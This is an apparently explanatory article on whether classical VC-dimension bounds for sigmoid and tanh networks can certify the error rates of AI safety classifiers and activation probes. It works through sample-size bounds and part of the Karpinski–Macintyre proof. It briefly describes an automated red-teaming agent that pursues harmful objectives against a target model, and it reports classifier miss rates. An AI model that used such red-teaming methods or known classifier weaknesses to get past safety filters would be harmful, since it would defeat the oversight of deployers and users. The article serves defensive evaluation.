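# VC-dimension bounds for sigmoid and tanh networks as error certificates for learned safety classifiers

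## Safety classifiers and what an error certificate would say

A safety classifier is a trained model that labels a prompt, an answer or a whole exchange as harmful or harmless. Companies that offer language models run such classifiers alongside the main model. Some block a request, such as one for help with a weapon, before the model answers, and others stop an answer partway through if it becomes dangerous. All of them make mistakes, and developers estimate how often by testing them on examples.

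Statistical learning theory, the mathematics of drawing conclusions about future cases from a finite set of examples, provides a proved upper limit on the error rate, which is stronger than an estimate. One classical family of limits depends on the VC dimension, a measure of how many different labellings a class of networks can produce. For networks of sigmoid and tanh units, the proved bounds on that dimension grow as fast as the fourth power of the number of weights. Whether such a limit could certify a safety classifier depends on the classifier's size, the number of labelled examples, and the exact guarantee required.

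### Learning from labels

Developers usually collect harmful and harmless text, label each piece under a written policy, and adjust the model until its outputs agree with the labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) says this takes thousands of examples and that a classifier trained this way is not given the policy itself. Because training fits only the labels, an error rate on "harmful" inputs is an error rate on inputs that a person or program labelled harmful.

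The harmless examples have to include hard cases as well as everyday traffic. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained classifiers for cyber misuse partly on innocent questions that look like attacks, such as a request to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. Cybersecurity experts chose and labelled both these questions and the short attack requests used as harmful examples.

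Much other harmful material is red-team data, which people or programs write to get harmful answers out of a model. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated version at Reflection AI. A language-model agent receives a harmful objective, sends messages to the target model, reads the replies, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try another approach. A second language model then cuts the recorded conversation into chunks and labels them. The training set also includes conversations from real use and from outside vendors, and totals 233,735 harmful and 807,337 harmless chunks. Chunks that the labelling model cannot decide on stay unlabelled and count in neither the training target nor the tests, so the published error rates cover only the clearer cases.

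### Probes, small models and large models

At every layer, a language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads these activations. It takes very little extra compute to run because the main model has already computed them. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system in which a probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges on for a more compute-intensive check. OpenAI serves two of its GPT-5.6 models with activation classifiers that can stop an unsafe answer during generation. Reflection AI's probe has 349,697 trainable weights, which are the numbers adjusted during training. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) built a much bigger probe with six layers. They report 12.6 million weights, though the layer widths they list imply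 about 13.9 million.

Other classifiers take the text itself as input. Developers make them by fine-tuning an existing language model, which means training it further on a narrower task. The small ones have tens of millions of weights. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, which labels an input "benign" or "malicious", comes in versions with 22 million and 86 million weights, and IBM offers a 38-million-weight model that detects hate, abuse and profanity.

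Large fine-tuned classifiers have billions of weights. Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0* (2026) has 3.8 billion and NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B* (2026) has 4 billion. Ollama's model library lists an 8-billion-weight version of Granite Guardian 4.1, which IBM Research released in April 2026, and NVIDIA (2025) gives 12 billion for Llama Guard 4. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models have up to 120 billion. These models read the policy each time they are used, but OpenAI has found that a dedicated classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can do better. The boundary between small and large classifiers is loose. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) presents a classifier with 0.8 billion weights that matches the strongest classifiers of completed answers, which are five to ten times its size.

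### Weights, units and the three running examples

Each unit in a network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds one more weight called the bias, and passes the sum z through a fixed curve. The sigmoid curve, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), rises from 0 to 1. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh(z) = (e^z − e^(−z))/(e^z + e^(−z)), has the same shape but rises from −1 to 1. Since tanh(z) = 2σ(2z) − 1, rescaling the weights and shifting the biases of a layered tanh network turns it into a sigmoid network with the same number of weights and biases. A theorem about one kind of network therefore carries over to the other.

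W is the number of trainable weights, including biases, and k is the number of units. All later calculations use the same three examples.

| Running example | Input | Structure | Trainable weights W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 4,096 activations | one output unit | 4,097 |
| Tanh probe | 4,096 activations | 64 tanh units and one output unit, so k = 65 | 262,273 |
| Language-model classifier | text | fine-tuned transformer | 8 billion, at 16 bits each |

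The linear probe computes σ(w·x + b), where x is the list of activations, w is a list of 4,096 weights and b is the bias. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives this basic form for Anthropic's probes. The input size comes from Llama-3.1-8B, an open model whose final layer produces 4,096 activations per token. Khatri and colleagues read the activations at the last token of the prompt.

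In the tanh probe, each of the 64 hidden units has 4,096 weights and a bias, for a total of 64 × 4,097 = 262,208 parameters. The output unit adds 64 weights and a bias. Reflection AI's probe has similar proportions, with most of its weights in the step that maps 5,120 activations to 64 features. But it uses the GELU activation function instead of tanh, and it carries a memory from one token to the next. The tanh probe is a simplified version of such systems, chosen because the classical theorems apply to it directly.

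The language-model classifier represents products like Granite Guardian 8B, whose weights fill 16 gigabytes. A transformer, the standard design of language models, contains operations besides sigmoid and tanh units, so the theorems must be extended before they apply to it.

In each case the classifier outputs a score and flags the input if the score exceeds a decision threshold τ. For the linear probe, σ(w·x + b) > τ holds exactly when w·x + b > ln(τ/(1 − τ)). At τ = 0.5 the right-hand side is 0, and at τ = 0.975 it is about 3.66. Moving the threshold therefore has the same effect as changing the bias, so it gives the probe no new labellings. Large models often end in the same way. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes a score computed by applying a softmax to the model's raw outputs for the words "yes" and "no", which is equivalent to taking the sigmoid of the difference between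 the two outputs.

Classifiers that score an answer token by token need a rule for combining the scores. HaloGuard 2.0 flags an answer if one token scores at least 0.975 or if two tokens in a row both score at least 0.70. The rule still gives a single verdict per answer, and errors are counted from those verdicts.

### Two error rates

A filter's miss rate (false negative rate) is the share of harmful inputs that it lets through, and its false alarm rate (false positive rate) is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging reduces misses but adds false alarms, so either rate means little without the other.

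Classical learning theory usually bounds the total error, the share of all inputs that the classifier gets wrong. If a share p of inputs is harmful, then

total error = p × miss rate + (1 − p) × false alarm rate.

Suppose that 1 input in 10,000 is harmful. A filter that blocks nothing has a miss rate of 100%, a false alarm rate of 0%, and a total error of 0.01%. A second filter misses 1% of harmful inputs and flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Out of a million inputs, it stops 99 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flags about 1,000 others, so its total error is 0.1%, ten times that of the filter that blocks nothing.

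When harmful inputs are rare, a bound on total error gives only a weak bound on misses. In the worst case every error is a miss, so the miss rate can be as high as the total error divided by p, the fraction of inputs that are harmful. If p is one in ten thousand, guaranteeing a miss rate below 1% this way requires proving a total error below one in a million. It is far easier to treat harmful inputs as a separate population. The miss rate is then an ordinary error rate over that population, so every theorem about error rates applies to it, with the number of harmful examples as the sample size.

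Developers already treat false alarms and misses separately. When Kramár and colleagues choose a threshold, they give false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of misses, because they want the classifier to flag almost no ordinary traffic. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's system flags 0.05% of traffic. If 1 in 10,000 inputs were harmful, even that rate would produce five flags for every harmful input. Harmful examples are much more common in training sets, making up about 22% of Reflection AI's labelled training chunks and half of the second of HaloGuard's two training sets. Accuracy measured on such a mixture does not carry over to live traffic, but a miss rate does not depend on the mixture.

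### What a certificate states

An error certificate is a statement, computed from data, that an error rate is at most ε, by a procedure that is wrong with probability at most δ. For the miss rate, let D be the distribution of harmful inputs met in use and let S be a sample of n examples drawn from it. The procedure takes S and computes a number ε(S), and it has to satisfy

Pr[miss rate ≤ ε(S)] ≥ 1 − δ,

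whatever D may be. The probability refers to the draw of the sample. With δ = 0.05, people speak of 95% confidence.

The parameter δ bounds the probability that the procedure produces a false certificate because of chance in drawing the sample. If a thousand laboratories each drew fresh examples and ran the procedure at δ = 0.05, on average no more than fifty would get a false certificate, and none could tell from its own sample whether its certificate was false. Once a developer has drawn the sample, the miss rate is fixed but unknown, and the certificate is either true or false. Assigning a 95% probability that this particular classifier is good enough would require a prior view of how good classifiers tend to be. Nor does δ measure how far the miss rate exceeds the certified bound when a certificate is false. It accounts only for chance in drawing the sample, not for wrong labels or changes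 in attacks.

Published work already contains statements close to this form. Alfano and colleagues ran several monitors on 3,217 harmless coding sessions, and some of the general-purpose language models among them flagged none. Since the true false alarm rate could still be above zero, the paper gives an upper limit of 0.12%, which amounts to an ε for that rate. The limit comes from a standard approximate formula for a 95% interval. A strict certificate would need a formula whose failure probability is proved rather than approximate, and exact versions exist for held-out examples.

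A certificate that is sound for one fixed classifier may not hold for a classifier selected from many. Kramár and colleagues train each kind of probe from 100 random starting points and keep the one that does best on validation data; Reflection AI's team searched 648 configurations. The selected classifier's good score is partly due to luck, and if each candidate's certificate has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance for the selected one can be higher. One remedy is a held-out bound, computed for the chosen classifier from examples that weren't used to train or choose it. Another is a uniform bound, which holds simultaneously for every classifier in a class, including whichever one training picks. VC bounds are uniform, and their ε is larger because they cover the whole class.

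Both remedies assume that the examples are drawn independently from the distribution of inputs the classifier will receive in use. Related examples violate the independence assumption. The 25,004 harmful chunks in Reflection AI's main test come from only 2,828 conversations, many of them related to one another, so they carry less information than 25,004 independent draws would. Alfano and colleagues therefore keep related conversations together when they estimate their uncertainty on that test.

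A mismatch between the sample and real use can be harder to notice. In HaloGuard's first training set, all but 3,122 of the 144,721 harmful answers were harmful from the first token, so a classifier could score well by judging the prompt and ignoring the answer. Lenin and colleagues tested for this by pairing a safe and a harmful answer to the same prompt, and the classifier got only 13.9% of the pairs right. A certificate computed from data like the training set could have been valid for such data without bounding the classifier's error on the pairs.

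### The test of usability

A certificate is usable if it can show, with 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), that the miss rate is below 1% (ε < 0.01), using at most 100,000 labelled harmful examples (n ≤ 100,000). This standard applies to every bound in the following sections.

Requiring a miss rate below 1% is reasonable. If an attacker's attempts were independent draws from the same distribution, 100 attempts against a filter with a 1% miss rate would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Measured miss rates are often higher. The probe of Khatri and colleagues missed 1.5% of harmful prompts in a data set of plain requests and 18.6% in each of two others, and Reflection AI's missed 6.9% of harmful chunks at its more sensitive setting. No valid procedure would certify those classifiers below 1% on those data. The calculations therefore test the bounds on the most favourable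 case, a classifier that makes no mistakes on its examples. If a bound stays above 1% even then, it cannot certify any classifier of that kind below 1%.

The limit of 100,000 harmful examples roughly matches what developers have. HaloGuard's two English training sets together contain 198,003 harmful answers, and Reflection AI's contains 233,735 harmful chunks, but programs generated much of this material and labelled all of Reflection AI's. AEGIS 2.0, a public data set of labelled conversations, has about 26,000 entries, including harmless ones. Lenin and colleagues report that Mistral trained Shieldstral on 54.1 million samples of all kinds. A bound that needs 200,000 harmful examples would therefore be worth reconsidering, but developers do not have enough data for one that needs billions.

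The test doesn't measure false alarms, so a filter that flags everything would pass it. A developer would therefore want a second certificate for the false alarm rate. If each certificate holds with 95% confidence, both hold with at least 90% confidence. Harmless examples are much easier to collect than harmful ones, so the supply of harmful examples is the limiting factor.

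## VC dimension and the sample bounds built on it

A uniform bound has to cover every classifier that training might pick. The simplest case is a finite list of M classifiers. If a fixed classifier misses more than a share ε of harmful inputs, the probability that it catches all of n independent harmful examples is below (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound), so the probability that some classifier on the list misses more than a share ε of harmful inputs yet catches all n examples is at most M·e^(−εn).

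A linear probe's weights can be any real numbers, so M is infinite and the argument fails. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis fixed this in the late 1960s by counting labellings instead of classifiers. Infinitely many probes can produce only finitely many labellings of a finite set of examples, and the VC dimension limits how many.

### Shattering

A class of classifiers shatters a set of m inputs if, for each of the 2^m ways to label them harmful or harmless, some classifier in the class produces that labelling. The VC dimension d of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters, or infinity if it shatters sets of every size.

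The simplest case is a classifier that reads one number and flags the input if the number exceeds a threshold. Such classifiers shatter any single point, since a threshold below the point flags it and a threshold above it does not. No threshold flags the smaller of two numbers without also flagging the larger, so these classifiers cannot shatter a pair of points, and their VC dimension is 1.

Next, let each classifier flag everything on one side of a straight line in the plane. Three points that form a triangle have eight labellings, and some line produces each of them. Half-planes can't shatter any set of four points. If one point lies in the triangle formed by the other three, no line can separate it from them. If the four points are the corners of a four-sided figure, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. The VC dimension of half-planes is therefore 3. Half-planes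 can't shatter three points on a single line, since any half-plane that contains the outer two also contains the middle one. But the definition requires only one shattered set of three points.

A linear classifier on r inputs flags x when w·x + b > 0, and its class has VC dimension r + 1. The class shatters the set of r + 1 points made up of the origin and the r points that have one coordinate equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. For any choice of labels, +1 for harmful and −1 for harmless, let y₀ be the label of the origin and yᵢ the label of the point whose i-th coordinate is 1. Setting b = y₀ and wᵢ = yᵢ − y₀ makes w·x + b equal the right label at every point. No set of r + 2 points can be shattered, because by Radon's theorem any such set can be split into two groups whose convex hulls (the regions that the points span) overlap, and no flat boundary can separate those groups.

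The linear probe takes 4,096 activations as input, so d = 4,097, equal to its number of weights. It can shatter any 4,097 activation vectors in general position, meaning none lies in the flat space spanned by the others. Some probe would therefore fit that many training examples perfectly even if their labels were random, so a perfect fit is no evidence of a low error rate.

The VC dimension of a linear classifier matches its number of weights, but this does not hold for classifiers in general. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the counterexample of a classifier that flags a number x when sin(ax) is positive. It has one adjustable weight, a, but infinite VC dimension, because the sine wave can oscillate fast enough to match any labelling of suitably placed points. Sigmoid and tanh networks have finite VC dimension, but their number of weights alone does not prove it.

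### The growth function

The growth function Π(n) is the largest number of different labellings that a class can produce on n inputs. For thresholds on a line, Π(n) = n + 1, because the labelling depends only on how many of the n points lie above the threshold. In general, Π(n) = 2^n up to n = d, since the class shatters some set of each of those sizes. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, proved that a growth function is either equal to 2^n for every n or at most a fixed power of n plus one. Nothing lies in between. The sharp form is

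Π(n) ≤ C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d) ≤ (en/d)^d for n ≥ d ≥ 1,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n, and e is about 2.718. Mathematicians call this the Sauer–Shelah lemma, after Norbert Sauer and Saharon Shelah, who published it independently in 1972. For half-planes it allows at most 176 of the 1,024 labellings of ten points, and at most 1,351 of the 1,048,576 labellings of twenty.

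Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1989), in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, sketch a proof by induction on n. The proof sets aside one input, x, and considers the labellings that the class produces on the other n − 1. Each labelling extends to x either in one way or in both, with x harmful and with x harmless. The number of labellings of all n inputs therefore equals the number on n − 1 inputs plus the number that extend in both ways. Those that extend in both ways cannot shatter a set of d inputs, because adding x would then give a shattered set of d + 1, so they behave like a class of dimension at most d − 1. If Φ_d(n) denotes the sum in the lemma, the total is at most Φ_d(n − 1) + Φ_(d−1)(n − 1), which equals Φ_d(n) by the rule that generates Pascal's triangle.

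### The Vapnik–Chervonenkis inequality

Draw n examples independently from a distribution. Each classifier in the class has an observed error rate on those examples and a true error rate on the whole distribution. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that for n ≥ 2/ε², the probability that these two rates differ by more than ε for even one classifier in the class is at most

4Π(2n)·exp(−nε²/8).

The proof begins by replacing the true error rate with a quantity that depends on only finitely many inputs. Counting labellings of the n examples is not enough without this step, because two classifiers can agree on all n examples and still have different error rates on inputs outside the sample.

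The proof compares the real sample with a hypothetical second sample of n examples from the same distribution, usually called the ghost sample. If some classifier's error rate on the real sample differs from its true rate by more than ε, then by Chebyshev's inequality the probability that its rate on the ghost sample is off by more than ε/2 is at most 1/(nε²), which is at most 1/2 because n ≥ 2/ε². So with probability at least 1/2, the ghost sample gives a rate within ε/2 of the true rate, and the classifier's rates on the two samples then differ by more than ε/2. The probability that some classifier's observed and true rates differ by more than ε is therefore at most twice the probability that some classifier's rates on the real and ghost samples differ by more than ε/2.

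All 2n examples are independent draws from one distribution, so it makes no difference which of them belong to the real sample. Vapnik and Chervonenkis average over every possible ordering of the 2n examples. In the modern version that Zhao sketches, each real example has a ghost partner, and a fair coin flip determines whether the two swap places. Once the 2n examples and one labelling of them are fixed, the positions of the errors are fixed too, and only the coin flips are random. The error rates of the two halves differ by ε/2 or more only if the flips are very uneven, which happens with probability at most 2·exp(−nε²/8).

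The union bound completes the proof. Two classifiers that label all 2n examples alike make the same errors on them, before and after any swap. Even an infinite class therefore gives at most Π(2n) distinct cases, and the probability that any of them has a large difference in error between the two samples is at most 2Π(2n)·exp(−nε²/8). Doubling this to account for the ghost sample gives the inequality. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, Π(2n) grows at most polynomially in n when the VC dimension is finite, so the bound tends to zero as n grows. With an infinite VC dimension, Π(2n) would be 2^(2n), and the bound would be vacuous at every sample size.

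### Sample sizes with and without training errors

A stronger bound holds for classifiers that make no errors on their sample. Suppose that such a classifier has a true error rate above ε. With probability at least 1/2, the ghost sample contains at least εn/2 of its errors. A random reordering would then have to put every one of these errors in the ghost half, and the probability of that is at most 2^(−εn/2). Blumer and colleagues conclude that the probability that any classifier with a true error rate above ε fits the sample perfectly is at most 2Π(2n)·2^(−εn/2). Using the Sauer–Shelah lemma, they show that this is at most δ once

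n ≥ max[(4/ε)·log₂(2/δ), (8d/ε)·log₂(13/ε)].

The result holds for any rule that determines the true labels, so it also covers the case where all n examples are harmful. If the probe catches all of them, its miss rate is at most ε with confidence 1 − δ, even though the developer also trained it on harmless examples.

Most trained classifiers make some errors on their training data, and for them the general inequality applies. Setting it equal to δ and solving for n gives a sample size of order

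(d·log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε².

The 1/ε² factor makes the required sample large when ε is small. To show that a bad classifier would have made at least one error, a developer needs about 1/ε examples for each unit of d, ignoring the logarithmic factor. Telling a true error rate of 11% from one of 10% is harder, because random variation in the observed rate shrinks only as 1/√n. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) credits Michel Talagrand's 1994 work with removing the log(1/ε) factor, but the 1/ε² factor remains.

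When the observed error rate is small but not zero, Blumer and colleagues use a theorem of Vapnik's to get a bound that requires fewer samples. The probability that any classifier with a true error rate above ε has an observed rate of at most half its true rate is below 8Π(2n)·exp(−nε/16). A classifier with an observed error rate of at most 0.5% can therefore get a certificate of 1%, and the required sample size still grows like 1/ε.

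### The worst-case lower bound

Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues (1989), in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, proved that any method that learns a class of VC dimension d to error ε on every distribution needs at least (d − 1)/(32ε) examples. The bound holds even if the method has unlimited computing power and can output a classifier from outside the class.

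The proof constructs a distribution on which learning is hard. For the linear probe and ε = 1%, the distribution covers 4,097 activation vectors that the class shatters. One vector occurs 92% of the time, and the other 4,096 share the remaining 8% equally and have random labels. The lower bound is 4,096/0.32 = 12,800 examples. A sample of that size contains about 1,024 draws of rare vectors, so at least half of the rare vectors will almost certainly be missing from it. Because the class shatters the whole set, the labels in the sample give no information about the missing vectors, and any method gets half of those wrong on average. These errors alone give an average error rate of at least 2%.

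If the method gets the common vector right, its error rate is at most 8%. Since the average error rate is at least 2%, the error rate is above 1% with probability greater than 1/7. The published theorem covers δ only up to 1% because it also has to hold for very small classes. For a class as large as the linear probe's, the same argument gives a failure probability of about 14%, so the figure of 12,800 also holds at δ = 5%.

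Ehrenfeucht and colleagues did not seriously try to find the best constant. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) improved theirs by a factor of 8/3, which raises the figure to about 34,000 examples. They also stress that far more examples are necessary when even the best possible classifier makes some errors.

These lower bounds concern total error. The miss rate alone has no such bound, because a filter that flags everything has a miss rate of zero without any training.

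### What the optimal learners removed

For a class that contains a perfect classifier, the 1989 upper bound grows like (d/ε)·log(1/ε), while the lower bound grows like d/ε. Steve Hanneke closed this gap in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (2015). PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the standard name for learning to error ε with confidence 1 − δ. Building on work by Hans Simon, Hanneke removed the logarithmic factor from the upper bound with an algorithm that trains many classifiers on parts of the data and takes their majority vote.

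Later researchers looked for simpler methods with the same guarantee, and Kasper Green Larsen showed in 2023 that bagging, which trains each voter on a random resample of the data, is one of them. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, proved that three voters are enough. Their method splits the sample into three equal blocks, trains one error-free classifier on each, and takes the majority verdict. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of the vote is at most

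10⁷·(d + ln(1/δ))/n.

This bound settles how the required sample size grows with d and ε, but its constant is too large for it to be useful as a numerical certificate. For a vote of three linear probes, an error bound of 1% would take about 4.1 trillion examples. That is more than 100,000 times the number from the 1989 formula, even though the newer bound grows more slowly.

The theorem also covers only the vote. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues cite an earlier result that, for every d, there is a class in which some method that always fits its sample needs on the order of (d/ε)·log(1/ε) examples. A general bound for a single classifier with no training errors must therefore keep the logarithm. In the setting with training errors, picking the classifier with the fewest is already optimal up to a constant factor, as *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* notes, so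 there was no logarithmic gap for another algorithm to close.

### Learning and certifying

Sample-size formulas are easy to misread because they can serve two purposes, which can require very different amounts of data. One is to tell a researcher, before any data arrive, how many examples a learning method needs to reach error ε on every possible distribution. The other is to help a developer determine a finished classifier's error rate on one distribution.

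Lower bounds concern how many examples a learner needs when the distribution is hard. If a developer trains a linear probe on 5,000 examples, and harmful and harmless activations happen to lie far apart, the probe may well have an error rate of 0.1%. This does not contradict the lower bound of 12,800 examples, which is proved for a distribution of 4,096 rare cases with unrelated labels. The developer could also confirm the low error rate with far fewer fresh examples than any uniform bound would require. The guarantees for majority votes also concern learning, and they assume that some classifier in the class is perfect, which a developer usually cannot check.

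The VC upper bounds serve both purposes because they are uniform. A developer can use the number of examples and the observed error rate to calculate a certificate for the trained classifier. Blumer and colleagues point out this advantage of the older 1/ε² bounds. Those bounds require more data than the bound for a perfect fit, but they make the observed error rate of any half-space an accurate estimate of its true error rate, even if no half-space fits the data. If the upper bound is 34 million examples, a probe trained on fewer may still be good, but this method of proof cannot rule out that it is bad.

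### The linear probe, worked through

The linear probe's class is the class of half-spaces, to which Blumer and colleagues apply their own formula. With d = 4,097, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the two terms are

(4/0.01)·log₂(40) ≈ 2,129

(8 × 4,097/0.01)·log₂(1,300) ≈ 3,277,600 × 10.34 ≈ 33.9 million.

The larger term sets the sample size and does not contain δ, so requiring 99.9% confidence instead of 95% would leave the answer unchanged. Part of the number comes from the algebra used to get a simple formula. Solving 2Π(2n)·2^(−εn/2) = δ numerically, with (2en/d)^d in place of Π(2n), reduces it to 11.4 million. The same substitution gives the other upper bounds in the table.

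| Guarantee for the linear probe at ε = 1%, δ = 5% | Examples |
|---|---|
| Lower bound for learning on every distribution | 12,800 |
| No observed errors, solved numerically | 11.4 million |
| No observed errors, by the 1989 formula | 33.9 million |
| Observed error rate of at most 0.5% | 75.5 million |
| Any observed error rate, to within ±1 percentage point | 5.2 billion |

When certifying the miss rate, the sample size in the four upper bounds includes only harmful examples, while the sample size in the lower bound includes both harmful and harmless labelled examples.

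It is also possible to fix the number of examples and ask what the inequalities certify. With one million, the Sauer–Shelah lemma limits the labellings of the doubled sample to (2en/d)^d, whose natural logarithm is 4,097 × ln(1,327) ≈ 29,460. Setting 4Π(2n)·exp(−nε²/8) equal to 0.05 then gives

ε = √(8 × (29,460 + ln 80)/1,000,000) ≈ 0.49.

The margin is about ±49 percentage points. If the probe misses 2% of a million harmful examples, the inequality guarantees only that its true miss rate is below about 51%. If the probe catches all million, the tighter bound for a perfect fit limits its true miss rate to at most 8.5%.

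The usability test allows 100,000 harmful examples. With that many, even for the linear probe, the smallest of the three running examples, the general inequality gives a margin above 100 percentage points, so it is vacuous. The bound for a perfect fit is not vacuous, but the lowest miss rate it can certify is 58%. To certify 1%, even the numerical solution requires 114 times as many harmful examples as the test allows.

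## The upper bound for sigmoid and tanh networks

The linear probe has a VC dimension of exactly 4,097, which takes only a few lines to prove, but the exact value for the tanh probe is unknown. The general theorem for sigmoid and tanh networks gives an upper bound that grows as (Wk)^2, where W is the number of weights and k is the number of units. For the tanh probe, the bound is about 2.9 × 10^14. Until the early 1990s, it was unclear whether such networks had a finite VC dimension.

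### Why finiteness was in doubt

The one-weight classifier that flags x when sin(ax) > 0 has infinite VC dimension. It shatters any inputs x₁, …, x_N that are rationally independent, meaning that a sum of them with rational coefficients is zero only when every coefficient is zero. As a varies, the angles ax₁, …, ax_N, modulo a full turn, come arbitrarily close to every combination of N angles. For any labelling, some value of a therefore gives each sine the required sign.

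The sigmoid does not oscillate, so it might seem that a smooth, steadily increasing activation function is safe. Eduardo Sontag showed in *Feedforward Nets for Interpolation and Classification* (1992) that it need not be. A function of the kind Sontag used is

s(z) = 1/2 + arctan(z)/π + cos(z)/(7(1 + z²)).

The function s(x) tends to 0 as x → −∞ and to 1 as x → ∞, and it increases everywhere because the slope of the arctangent term always outweighs that of the cosine term. A network with one input and two hidden units can compute s(ax) + s(−ax) − 1. The arctangent terms cancel, which leaves 2cos(ax)/(7(1 + a²x²)). This has the same sign as cos(ax), so the network can shatter sets of every size.

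*Elementary superexpressive activations* (Yarotsky, 2021) gives a more extreme example. Its activation is bounded and strictly increasing, but a network of fixed size that uses it can approximate any continuous function on a cube as closely as desired, just by changing its weights. A proof that sigmoid networks have finite VC dimension must therefore use some property of the exponential function beyond smoothness and monotonicity.

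### Finiteness without a number

In *Finiteness Results for Sigmoidal Neural Networks* (1993), Angus Macintyre and Sontag found such a property in model theory, the branch of logic that studies which sets a formula can define. The property is called o-minimality. A collection of functions on the real numbers is o-minimal if every set of real numbers that a formula can define with them is a finite union of points and intervals. The sine function fails this condition because the formula sin(x) = 0 defines infinitely many points. Alex Wilkie proved that the exponential function satisfies it, and the sigmoid can be written in terms of the exponential. Sigmoid networks therefore have finite VC dimension, because Michael Laskowski proved that in an o-minimal setting every family of sets defined by a single formula does.

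Laskowski's proof uses Ramsey's theorem, a result about unavoidable patterns in very large sets. Karpinski and Macintyre (1995) note in *Polynomial Bounds for VC Dimension of Sigmoidal Neural Networks* that this rules out realistic estimates.

The same limitation affects recent work. In *Every Feedforward Neural Network Definable in an o-Minimal Structure Has Finite Sample Complexity*, Kratsios, Cousins and colleagues (2026) show that nearly every fixed-size network in current use has finite sample complexity, including transformers with a fixed sequence length. They prove that C·(K + log(1/δ))/ε² examples are enough, where K depends on the architecture, but they do not compute K, and a developer cannot calculate ε without it. They conclude that finite sample complexity is too coarse to distinguish one standard architecture from another.

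Wolfgang Maass's 1993 lecture notes listed as an open problem whether the VC dimension of sigmoid networks grows at most polynomially with the number of weights. Marek Karpinski and Macintyre proved in 1995 that it does. The steps below follow the fuller version of their proof, *Polynomial Bounds for VC Dimension of Sigmoidal and General Pfaffian Neural Networks* (1997).

### From shattered inputs to regions of weight space

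Let f(x, w) be the output, before thresholding, of the network with weights w on input x. The network flags x when f(x, w) > 0. The proof fixes the inputs and treats f as a function of the weights.

For a fixed input a, the equation f(a, w) = 0 describes a surface in the W-dimensional space of weights, separating the settings at which the network flags a from those at which it does not. With V inputs there are V surfaces, which cut weight space into regions. If the network shatters the V inputs, there are 2^V weight settings that each label the inputs differently. Any path between two of these settings must cross a surface, so each setting lies in a different region and there must be at least 2^V regions.

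For example, suppose a classifier has two weights, w and b, and flags the number x when wx + b > 0. Each input gives a line through the origin of the (w, b) plane, and V such lines cut the plane into 2V sectors. Since 2V is at least 2^V only for V = 1 and V = 2, the VC dimension is at most 2, which is its exact value.

For a general network, some of the 2^V settings might lie on a surface. Karpinski and Macintyre avoid this by replacing each surface f(a, w) = 0 with two nearby surfaces, f(a, w) = ε and f(a, w) = −ε. They take ε smaller than every nonzero value of |f| at the chosen settings, so different labellings still belong to different regions. They also vary ε slightly between inputs. By Sard's theorem, almost every choice puts the surfaces in general position. Any j of them then either have no common point or meet in a smooth set of dimension W − j, and more than W of them have no common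 point.

### Counting the regions

Hugh Warren proved in 1968 that the number of regions is at most the total number of connected pieces in all the intersections of the surfaces. The total includes the whole space, which counts as the intersection of no surfaces. For example, three lines in general position in a plane give one piece for the plane, three for the lines and three for their crossing points. The total is seven, which is also the number of regions the lines cut the plane into.

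Let B be an upper bound on the number of connected pieces in any single intersection. To pick j surfaces that might meet, choose j of the V inputs and then one of the two surfaces for each, which can be done in 2^j·C(V, j) ways. Adding up the cases from j = 0 to j = W gives

2^V ≤ B·(2eV/W)^W.

The left side doubles with every extra input, while the right side grows only as a fixed power of V. The inequality therefore fails once V is large enough, just as the Sauer–Shelah lemma limits V in the classical theory. Karpinski and Macintyre solve it for a more general kind of classifier, which combines the signs of s different functions, and obtain

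VCdim ≤ 2·log₂B + (16 + 2·log₂s)·W.

A network with one output has s = 1, so the second term is 16W.

The argument so far works for any smooth activation, and only B depends on the activation. B does not grow with V, because at most W surfaces can meet. If f is a polynomial of degree d in the weights, a theorem of John Milnor lets us take B = 2·(2d)^W. The VC dimension is then at most of order W·log d, which Paul Goldberg and Mark Jerrum had already proved for polynomials. Sigmoid networks need a comparable theorem for equations that contain exponentials.

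### Khovanskii's theorem and the fourth power

Askold Khovanskii supplied that theorem in work collected in the book *Fewnomials* (1991). Its simplest case concerns a sum of q exponentials in one variable,

c₁e^(a₁x) + … + c_q·e^(a_q·x),

with distinct exponents and nonzero coefficients. Such a sum has at most q − 1 zeros. To prove this, divide the sum by its first exponential, which turns the first term into a constant, and then differentiate, which removes the constant. Between any two zeros of a function its derivative has a zero, so each round removes one term and loses at most one zero from the count. The limit depends on the number of exponentials and not on the size of the exponents. No such limit holds for the sine function, which can have as many zeros in an interval as desired if its frequency is high enough.

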